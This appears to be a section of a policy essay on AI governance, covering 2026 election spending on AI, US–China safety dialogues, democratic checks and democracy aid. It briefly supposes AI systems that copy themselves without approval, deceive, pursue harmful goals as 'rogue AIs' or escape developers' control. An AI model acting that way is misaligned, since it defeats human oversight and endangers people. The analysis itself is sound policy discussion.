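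Two networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, which has large donations from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, wants light rules and a national law that overrides state ones. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry's power.

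| Contest | Spending or campaign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic primary, New York's 12th District | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, an author of the state's AI safety law, and about $15 million for him | Bores lost to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety |
| South Carolina Senate seat | $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future for the Republican, Darline Graham | Graham lost |
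| Six races chosen by Tomorrow Together, which supports AI and data-centre rules | Spending for or against candidates | Its side won all six |
| 41 ballot measures on data centres | Mostly local campaigns | The industry lost 40 |

The figures on the first two contests, from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), suggest that money made little difference for either side. The six wins are weak evidence that spending helped. If each candidate had an 80% chance without any help, all six would win about 26% of the time, and a national swing to the Democrats made a clean sweep more likely. Success rates can also mislead. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the cryptocurrency industry's largest super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

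Only the ballot measures changed policy directly. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judges that AI decided few other votes, but cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Local voters worried mainly about electricity, water and land. Their bans do not require any company to test a model, and could push data centres to places such as the Gulf, where they are easier to attack.

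The elections may still lead to national rules. The Democratic congresswoman Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, says her party can't wait until 2028. Hashim's early count gave Democrats as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats would therefore need Republican help even if they were united, and Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, doubt that Democrats will be united.

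### Does pressure handicap open societies?

Campaigners can march in Washington much more easily than in Beijing, so public pressure mostly restrains democracies. Whether this gives rival countries an advantage depends on which policies the campaigners win. If the United States led China by six months, a rule that added one month of testing before each release would reduce the lead to five months and leave it there. A ban on data centres that slowed American progress by a fifth would eliminate the lead in 30 months, if Chinese progress continued as before. The risk of helping rivals is therefore a much stronger objection to measures that slow development for years without making it safer than to testing requirements, against which it is fairly weak.

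Public pressure can also push a government towards a race. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. In 1983 Reagan offered a frightened public a space-based missile defence as an alternative to a nuclear freeze, and the project complicated arms control for years. Americans seem cautious about AI now, but a sudden Chinese breakthrough could change their minds, as Sputnik did in 1957.

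A campaign can fail if it becomes one party's cause. In September 2026 Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and blamed his Democratic opponents for public concern, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The Republican senator Josh Hawley does want to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) places him at odds with much of his party. The ozone treaty succeeded under a Republican president, partly because neither party had made opposing it a test of loyalty.

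Companies can also use a campaign for their own ends. Anthropic's money helps Public First compete with a much richer industry, but it also ties the campaign for safeguards to a company that those safeguards would regulate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises a leaked draft bill from the company that would override so much state law that it might be no better than no bill. Foreign governments may also try to influence campaigns. Reagan said in 1982 that foreign agents were helping to instigate the nuclear freeze movement. The FBI concluded the next year that Soviet-backed groups had tried to influence the movement but did not control it. The risk of such influence is a reason for campaigners to disclose their funding, but it is a poor reason to ignore their arguments.

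### What people can do in China

Chinese citizens can criticise particular harms more freely than they can organise against them. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much online criticism of the government in place but removed posts that might bring people together to act. Delivery workers faced the same limit. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that delivery companies' algorithms set such short deadlines that riders had to break traffic laws. The companies relaxed some deadlines, and the government later added protections for such workers to its rules on algorithms. But in February 2021 police detained Chen Guojiang, who had organised riders to help one another, and held him for most of a year.

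Individuals have also used the courts. Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that required visitors to submit to facial recognition, and in 2021 a court ordered the park to delete his data. Such a lawsuit can restrain a company but would probably not restrain the security services, which are the largest users of the technology.

Large protests occasionally coincide with a change in national policy. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid-19 lockdowns, and shortly afterwards the government dropped most of its controls. It had begun to relax them before the protests, and the virus was already spreading out of control, so the protesters probably hastened the decision without causing it. People would be much less likely to protest about an AI danger that had no visible victims.

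Chinese scientists and companies have more room to address AI risks, provided they work with the government. Andrew Yao, one of China's most prominent computer scientists, has publicly warned about catastrophic risks from AI. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments, and in 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks. A Chinese employee who publicly accused a national champion of recklessness, as Coxon accused Anthropic, would take a much greater personal risk. In January 2020, police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the virus that causes Covid-19.

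### Unofficial dialogues between the United States and China

Scientists have tried to repeat the Pugwash approach with AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao and Bengio helped to found, first met in Britain in October 2023. Leading Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing the following March and agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that AI should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Others concerned deception, weapons of mass destruction and serious cyberattacks.

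The agreement showed that Chinese and Western experts worry about similar dangers, which weakens the claim that China would never take loss of control seriously. But it has not visibly slowed anyone's AI development. Irwin and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group METR that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic doubled within a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's development work. People still supervise that work, so it may not cross the red line as written, but it is getting closer.

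The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held another dialogue since 2019, mainly on military AI. Its members were discussing limits on dangerous military uses of AI years before Biden and Xi reached their 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. These discussions may have prepared officials for the agreement, but both governments already had good reasons to want it, and historians can't yet check because they don't have the kind of archives that Evangelista used.

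Political tension can reduce unofficial contacts between scientists when they are most needed. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Pugwash faced similar restrictions, but in 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss security, so even a small meeting could introduce new ideas. Chinese and American AI researchers already read one another's papers, so an unofficial dialogue now adds most if its members can reach leaders who don't read those papers, or can work out methods of verification that officials are not yet ready to discuss.

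Such work is slow. The ABM Treaty came fifteen years after the first Pugwash conference, and fifteen years after the first AI safety dialogue will be 2038.

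## How democratic institutions can be strengthened, and what it achieves

Campaigners and whistleblowers can reveal a dangerous AI project, but stopping one usually takes a legislature, a court or a regulator. If democracies make safer decisions because their leaders face checks, strengthening those checks should lower the risk. The table lists the main proposals.

| Measure | How it could lower AI risk | Main weakness |
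|---|---|---|
| Technical staff and AI tools for legislatures, courts and auditors | They can test what companies and ministries tell them | Knowledge is little use without the power to act |
| Limits on the executive's use of AI | A leader cannot replace reluctant officials with obedient machines | The executive may ignore the limits |
| Transparency duties for developers | Outsiders learn about a danger before it causes an accident | Companies may leave out what matters most |
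| Citizens' assemblies | Ordinary people get time to study a difficult question | Governments can ignore the answer |
| Protection of elections and independent media | Voters can discover and remove a reckless government | Elections may come too late |
| Aid to democracy abroad | More governments can correct mistakes | Few recipients build advanced AI |

Researchers have studied most of these measures, but usually as remedies for corruption, polarisation or election fraud. Applying their results to AI involves some guesswork.

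### Expertise, limits and disclosure

Rose Hadshar of Forethought told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that checks and balances evolved over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities, and may not work at the speed of AI. A ministry whose AI does the work of a million officials could easily act faster than the legislators who oversee it can follow. Hadshar therefore wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have the best AI systems too. Nobody has measured what such access would achieve, so the case for it rests on argument.

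Suppose an agency uses AI to make a million decisions a year, and 100 of them are unlawful. An auditor who reads 1,000 at random has about a 10% chance of finding at least one. An AI system that screened every decision might catch 80 of the unlawful ones, but if it also wrongly flagged 1% of the lawful ones, the auditor's staff would have to sort through about 10,000 false alarms. Auditors therefore need more staff as well as better software.

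The US Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to provide it with technical advice. The office wrote about 750 reports and cost roughly $20 million a year, until a new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to save money. Congress's auditors have since rebuilt some of this capacity, and restoring the rest would cost little compared with other AI policies.

Courts can restrain a government's use of AI without understanding every detail of how it works. In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system that combined government records to identify people who might commit welfare fraud. The government refused to disclose how the system worked, and the court ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could check the system.

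Limits on the executive are mainly meant to prevent AI-enabled coups and slower seizures of power. A law could require military and police AI systems to refuse clearly illegal orders, ban AI systems loyal to one person, and make agencies keep records for independent inspectors. Enforcing such a law would be harder than writing it. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate abuses inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the legally required notice. Eight months later, a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

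Transparency duties, such as California's rule on publishing safety plans, depend on somebody using the information. Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles show how easily people can overestimate what disclosure achieves. In 2003 Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that displaying the grades in restaurant windows had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and found no such effect. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, so illness fell afterwards in neighbouring counties too. Publishing a safety plan may also have little effect unless a regulator can punish the company for breaking it.

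### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, organisers select people by lottery, give them balanced information, and ask them for recommendations after long discussion. Porter and Gibbons complain that voters have little reason to study politics. An assembly partly addresses this problem, because one voice among 100 may change the result.

In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues, and put the same survey questions to them and to a control group. The participants moved away from extreme positions, and their dislike of the other party fell sharply. This is good evidence that deliberation changes the people who take part, but it doesn't show that they reached better decisions, and the voters who didn't take part were as polarised as before.

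The influence of a citizens' assembly depends on how the government responds to its advice. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens began discussing abortion in November 2016, and 64% of its members favoured allowing it for any reason. In a referendum in May 2018, 66% of voters backed lifting the constitutional ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but then rejected some and weakened others. The members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

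AI could make assemblies cheaper and larger. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that people in discussion groups preferred an AI system's statement of their common ground to a human mediator's 56% of the time. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes other possible uses, such as checking facts, pointing out contradictions and helping people turn their experiences into arguments. It also reports warnings that the software could introduce bias or false information. These risks would be a particular concern for an assembly on AI safety if its software came from a company that its recommendations might restrict.

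AI can change a lot in eighteen months, so assemblies seem better suited to lasting questions, such as which decisions humans should never hand over to machines, than to rules about a particular generation of models.

### Elections and independent media

Elections let citizens remove a government that handles AI recklessly, provided votes are counted honestly. Power for Democracies, a research organisation that advises donors, looked for the best ways to protect the 2026 US elections. The most promising options it found included sending lawyers and independent poll monitors to contested districts, having trusted local officials explain security measures, and warning voters about false claims before they encounter them.

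Some evidence for election monitoring is unusually strong. Before Afghanistan's 2010 election, Michael Callen and James Long told officials at randomly selected polling centres that observers would photograph the results posted there. The announcement reduced theft of election materials by about 60% and votes for politically connected candidates by about 25%.

Auditors and journalists can reinforce each other. Brazil began auditing randomly selected municipalities in 2003, and Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that voters punished mayors whose audits revealed corruption, especially where local radio could spread the news. In a later study with Eric Avis, they estimated that an audit reduced future corruption by 8%, mainly because officials feared legal punishment. Information alone seems to do less. Researchers who coordinated seven experiments in six countries found that telling people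 how their politicians had performed had no overall effect on voting. Similarly, inspectors who can take an AI company to court are likely to achieve more than a campaign that tells voters about its safety record.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Besides stronger existing institutions, Bengio proposes a network of independent, non-profit laboratories, funded by several democracies, to build AI systems that defend humanity against "rogue AIs". He uses this term for powerful AI systems that pursue harmful goals, with or without human direction. The laboratories would be a backup in case regulation fails, because he thinks some country or company will probably evade even good rules.

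The laboratories would stay outside government control because a government might use their work against foreign rivals or its own opponents. They would be non-profit because investors would want products, and some safer designs, such as an AI that cannot act on its own, have fewer commercial uses. Their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards, distribute some of the funding and perhaps computing power, and work with a global body that included non-democracies.

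Spreading the work across laboratories in different democracies guards against the collapse of any one democracy. It should also help if one laboratory loses control of an AI system, because the others will have similarly powerful systems to respond with. Bengio therefore proposes that the laboratories share their advances with one another but keep defensive methods secret from everyone else, so that attackers cannot plan around them.

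The main objection is that the network could spread the capabilities it is meant to contain. Its defensive systems would have to outperform the most advanced rogue AIs, so they would be very dangerous in the wrong hands. Suppose each laboratory has a 3% chance each year of having a model stolen. Over five years, one laboratory has a 14% chance of at least one theft, while five have a 53% chance between them. Sharing makes this worse, because a thief who breaks into the weakest laboratory may get the best work of all five. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists "destructive chaos from weak actors" as one of three categories of catastrophic risk, alongside concentrated power and loss of control. The network addresses the last two but could make the first worse.

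Whether the trade is worthwhile depends largely on whether defenders can stop an attack after it starts. Four well-behaved AI systems might contain a fifth that was breaking into computer networks. They would be much less useful against an engineered virus that was already spreading, since even a perfectly designed vaccine takes time to manufacture. The objection is also somewhat weaker if companies already have equally dangerous models with worse security, because thieves could steal those instead.

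Secrecy would also make it hard for citizens to check what laboratories were doing, since much of the work would be hidden, and China would have to trust that a group of democracies working closely with their security services would never use their AI for dominance. Hadshar worries about putting all AI development into one international institution and prefers a model based on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, in which a shared governing body would give contracts to several competing developers. That would keep power divided, but the developers would still have commercial motives.

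No government has built the network Bengio proposed. The international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024, comes closest, but its members mainly test models built by others. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, in 2025.

### What democracy aid achieves

Democracy aid pays for things such as election administration, training for judges, and support for civil society and independent media. *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2003* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and Seligson, 2007) compared the democracy aid countries received from USAID, the American aid agency, with later changes in their democracy ratings. An extra $10 million was associated with a rise of about a quarter of a point on a 13-point scale. The average country received only $2.3 million a year, which corresponds to about 0.06 points. Other kinds of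 aid had no clear effect.

The result could be misleading if USAID sent money to countries that were already becoming more democratic. The researchers tested for this in several ways, such as removing every stable difference between countries and using other variables to predict aid. Their estimates of the effect of $10 million ranged from 0.18 to 0.31 points, so the result does not depend on a single method. However, none of these methods is as reliable as assigning aid at random.

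Later aid seems to have achieved much less. *Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues, 2018), a report for USAID, covered 145 countries and measured democracy on V-Dem's 100-point scale. It found that $10 million in aid was associated with a gain of about seven points between 1992 and 2000, but only 0.3 points between 2001 and 2014.

The higher figure looks doubtful. The 2007 estimate amounts to only about two points in 100 for nearly the same years, and according to the 2018 report, part of the decline may come from combining two sets of spending data. But some decline is plausible. In the 1990s many countries had just left communism or military rule and wanted help with new institutions. Later aid had less effect in countries that received a lot of US security assistance, where the US government may have cared more about keeping a friendly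 government than a democratic one.

Aid also has diminishing returns. In the 2018 report, $10 million produced a gain of about half a point in a country with no earlier democracy aid, but only a quarter of a point in one that had averaged $200 million a year. Aid worked better when spending was steady and concentrated on one or two kinds of programme, and less well in countries that were backsliding.

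Kelemen and Knutsen (2026) are more optimistic in *Democracy Aid*, a V-Dem policy brief. They cite a review of 90 studies that found democracy aid generally helpful, and a study of 126 countries in which European Union aid raised democracy scores. They recommend sending money through civil society, attaching political conditions, and choosing stable countries. The last recommendation suggests that aid is least effective where it is most needed, which is a problem for efforts to rescue failing democracies.

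Democracy aid is even more limited as a way to reduce AI risk, because the United States and China build most of the world's advanced AI and neither receives much such aid. A slightly better election in a country with no AI industry would do little to prevent a developer in California from losing control of an AI system. Aid could still help a country protect its laboratories or data centres from misuse, or make it a more reliable member of an international agreement.

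### Recovering from backsliding

Citizens may be able to restore a democracy that has declined. Nord and Lindberg (2025) see such recoveries as a source of hope. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, call that conclusion dangerously optimistic. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, also find that few countries recover fully. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as recovery.

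| Study | Cases | Test of recovery | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord and Lindberg | Democracies that began backsliding since 1994 | Democracy broke down and later returned | 42% |
| Somer and McCoy | 25 countries that have backslid since 1990 | Return to the original quality of democracy | 16% (four countries) |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Countries that lost and regained democracy since 1994 | The regained level lasted five years | About 10% (two countries) |

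Mali and Malawi, the two countries that passed the five-year test, both stopped being democratic in the sixth year. Before 1994, about 82% of such recoveries had lasted five years. Experts who use similar tests can disagree about a country. Somer and McCoy treat Sri Lanka as the only recovery that has lasted more than five years, whereas Bianchi and colleagues use it as an example of failure. Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency there in 2015 after promising to limit its powers, but in 2018 he provoked a constitutional crisis by replacing the prime minister with the man he had defeated in that election.

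Damage to a democracy lasts, according to Bianchi and colleagues, because the leaders who weaken it leave loyal judges and officials behind, and their successors are tempted to keep the extra powers. In Poland, a president and a constitutional court sympathetic to the previous government obstructed reforms after the 2023 election. Removing such officials lawfully is slow, but breaking the rules to remove them faster weakens the rule of law that the new government wants to restore. The problem could become worse if leaders gave these posts to AI systems that stayed loyal to them indefinitely.

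Preventing democratic backsliding looks more promising than reversing it. According to Nord and Lindberg, 54% of democracies have not backslid since 1994, but once backsliding began, democracy broke down in 40 of the 49 cases with a known outcome. Strong courts and long democratic experience made a breakdown less likely, while legislatures could do little once the decline had started. Where democracy survived, voters usually removed the leader responsible. Attempts to remove leaders by irregular means tended to backfire.

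Venezuela shows how much an opposition's tactics matter. Opponents of President Hugo Chávez tried a coup and a general strike in 2002 and 2003, then boycotted the 2005 legislative elections, which gave his party complete control of the legislature. In 2015 the opposition united behind joint candidates and won a large legislative majority, but Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, used the courts to strip the new legislature of its powers.

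### Choosing what to fund

Donors who want to protect democracy have little evidence to guide them. Power for Democracies' *What I Learned Trying to Find the Most Effective Democracy Charities* describes an attempt to provide some. Its researchers reviewed about 35 tactics, chose seven priority countries, interviewed roughly five experts on each country, and had two people score each organisation independently. Their first recommendations were groups in Argentina and Turkey that bring strategic lawsuits or give legal support.

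They found reasonable evidence for nonviolent resistance, strategic litigation and campaigns for legal reform, and weaker evidence for training journalists and involving citizens directly in decisions. For many other tactics, the available studies measured only short-term results, such as changes in attitude. They have not yet evaluated the impact of their own recommendations, so it is unclear whether donors who follow these recommendations do better than donors who rely on their own judgement.

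The work also took nine months, during which the researchers suspended their work on Hungary because of a proposed Hungarian law on foreign funding. Careful evaluation is therefore a poor way to respond to an emergency, but it can give donors a list of trustworthy organisations beforehand.

### The funding cuts

US aid for democracy abroad has shrunk sharply. The US government allocated about $14 billion to it in fiscal years 2018 to 2023, according to *Democracy Assistance* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor. USAID was responsible for about $9 billion of that. In January 2025 President Trump paused foreign development aid, and by July USAID had stopped running aid programmes.

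Other donors have not filled the gap. *Post-U.S. International Democracy Support* (Youngs and Carothers, 2026) reports that France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden have all cut democracy aid since early 2025, and that Britain cut it more than other aid. Some American funding survives, notably through the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress still supports.

The 2018 estimate gives a rough idea of the loss. USAID's $9 billion was about $1.5 billion a year, or $10 million a year for each of the 145 countries in that study. If the effect works equally in reverse, ending the aid would lower the average country's score by about 0.3 points in 100. That average can hide serious damage in countries where one American grant paid for an independent newspaper or a team of election monitors. The speed of the cuts matters too. Kelemen and Knutsen cite a study in which governments became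 more repressive after sudden reductions in aid to civil society.

Even before the cuts, the aid was poorly prepared for backsliding. GAO examined 12 awards in El Salvador, Georgia, Sri Lanka and Tunisia and found no plans for what to do if a recipient government turned against democracy. When that happened, officials moved money to non-governmental groups, which caused confusion and slowed the work.

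### A rough estimate of the effect on AI risk

Nobody has measured how much stronger institutions reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, but invented numbers can show what the answer depends on. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, that 30% of this risk runs through bad public decisions, and that a programme makes that part 1% smaller. The reduction in total risk is

0.10 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.0003

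or 0.03 percentage points, from 10% to 9.97%. The table varies the assumptions.

| Illustration | Chance of catastrophe | Share through bad public decisions | Cut in that share | Reduction in total risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 30% | 1% | 0.03 |
| Sceptical | 5% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| Hopeful | 20% | 50% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Programme limited to countries without advanced AI | 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.003 |

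The hopeful result is 1,000 times the sceptical one, though none of the inputs is absurd. The least certain input is how much a programme reduces the risk, because the studies of aid and audits measure democracy scores and corruption rather than catastrophes.

Reducing the risk by 0.03 percentage points could still be worth a lot. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, that reduction would save 3,000 lives on average, so a programme costing $1 billion would spend about $330,000 per life saved. American regulators often accept safety rules that cost more than $10 million per life saved. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the programme's cost falls to about $3,300 per life saved, which is comparable to what the best malaria charities spend.

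Direct safety work, such as better tests, stronger security for models and alignment research, competes for the same money. Suppose it addresses half of the total risk and $1 billion would reduce that half by 2%. Total risk would then fall by 0.1 percentage points, over three times as much as in the starting example. An institutional programme with the same budget would have to cut the part of the risk it addresses by 3.3% to match that. The overall chance of catastrophe doesn't affect this comparison because it multiplies both sides equally, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree about which kind of work is better value.

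Direct work probably deserves priority for most donors who care only about AI catastrophe, because its effects are easier to test and more direct. But direct and institutional work can depend on each other. Suppose the total risk is 10%, and researchers invent a safety method that would remove a fifth of it, or two percentage points, if the law made every developer use it. If better legislative staff raised the chance of such a law from 30% to 33%, they would reduce total risk by 0.06 percentage points, twice as much as in the starting example. They could achieve this only if the method existed, and careless developers might not use it unless the law required them to.

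### Speed, partisanship and rival states

Many institutional reforms may come too late. Building an independent court takes decades, and Nord and Lindberg found that countries that reversed their backsliding typically began to do so about five years after it started. If AI becomes extremely dangerous within two or three years, these reforms can do little about the initial danger. But a legislature can hire engineers, or an auditor can get access to advanced models, within months. These quick measures deserve priority if dangerous AI is likely to arrive soon, while slower reforms are worth pursuing in case there is more time.

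Defending democracy can also look like helping one party. Somer and McCoy write that uncertainty about a leader's intentions divides people who want to protect democracy. Some treat each action as ordinary politics, while others see a pattern that calls for emergency measures. In Turkey's 2010 referendum, the government bundled 26 constitutional amendments into a single package. Most were popular reforms, but a few helped the government fill the courts with loyalists. Many democrats voted yes under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes".

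Even neutral programmes can help one side. One reader of Power for Democracies' account questioned why it had recommended a group that raises voter turnout, since some of Trump's strongest supporters seldom vote. Higher turnout may still be good for democracy, but it is not a reliable way to stop a particular leader. Limits on the executive's use of AI could look less partisan if legislators passed them before an election but had them take effect afterwards, because neither party would know who was going to be in power.

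Rival governments often see democracy aid as an attack. Russia expelled USAID in 2012, accusing it of trying to influence elections, and since 2017 China has placed foreign non-governmental organisations under police supervision. According to Bianchi and colleagues, 130 countries adopted restrictions on such organisations between 1990 and 2024. These governments have selfish reasons to object, but their suspicion has some basis. Kelemen and Knutsen list closer alignment with the donor's foreign policy, including in UN votes, among the benefits donors can expect.

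This could make an AI race more dangerous. In the earlier example from the Armstrong model, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the chance of disaster from 60% to 67%. A programme could therefore add more risk by angering a rival than it removes by improving institutions elsewhere. The danger seems greatest if the United States appears to want regime change in Beijing. Domestic reforms and most existing aid largely avoid this danger. Youngs and Carothers note that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rarely direct their programmes at China.

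### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Politicians who worry about China may resist any measure that seems to slow AI down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives them a reason to support some of these measures anyway. Jackson, who works at RAND, draws on Perrow's theory of normal accidents and expects AI accidents to become a regular part of life. Jackson therefore argues that a country should judge its success by the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption.

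The "pentathlon" consists of five contests: to develop AGI, to use AI in the economy, to dominate the global AI market, to gain military power from AI, and to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Jackson argues that the sprint to develop advanced AI leads into a marathon, in which countries gradually collect the benefits. A resilient country could fail to develop advanced AI first and still benefit the most from it over time.

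For example, suppose one country starts using advanced AI two years before its rival. Both gain 100 units a year, but the first country loses 40 a year to accidents and its more resilient rival loses 20. The first country keeps 60 a year and the rival 80, so the rival catches up eight years after the first country started. If the rival lost 30 a year instead, it would catch up after 14 years.

Much of the work would concern how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. Jackson compares it to civil defence and to preparations for terrorist attacks after 2001, with roles for individuals, companies and local governments as well as national ones. Companies have much to improve, since only one in five said in a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte that they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

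Jackson's argument depends on accidents being survivable and the race being long. If superintelligence gave the winner a decisive strategic advantage within months, the rival would not get its eight years. Resilience also protects a country less when accidents spread from abroad. Authoritarian governments can build backup power stations and train emergency workers too, so the argument supports capable institutions in general. Democracies would have an advantage mainly if their courts, journalists and auditors helped them learn from accidents faster.
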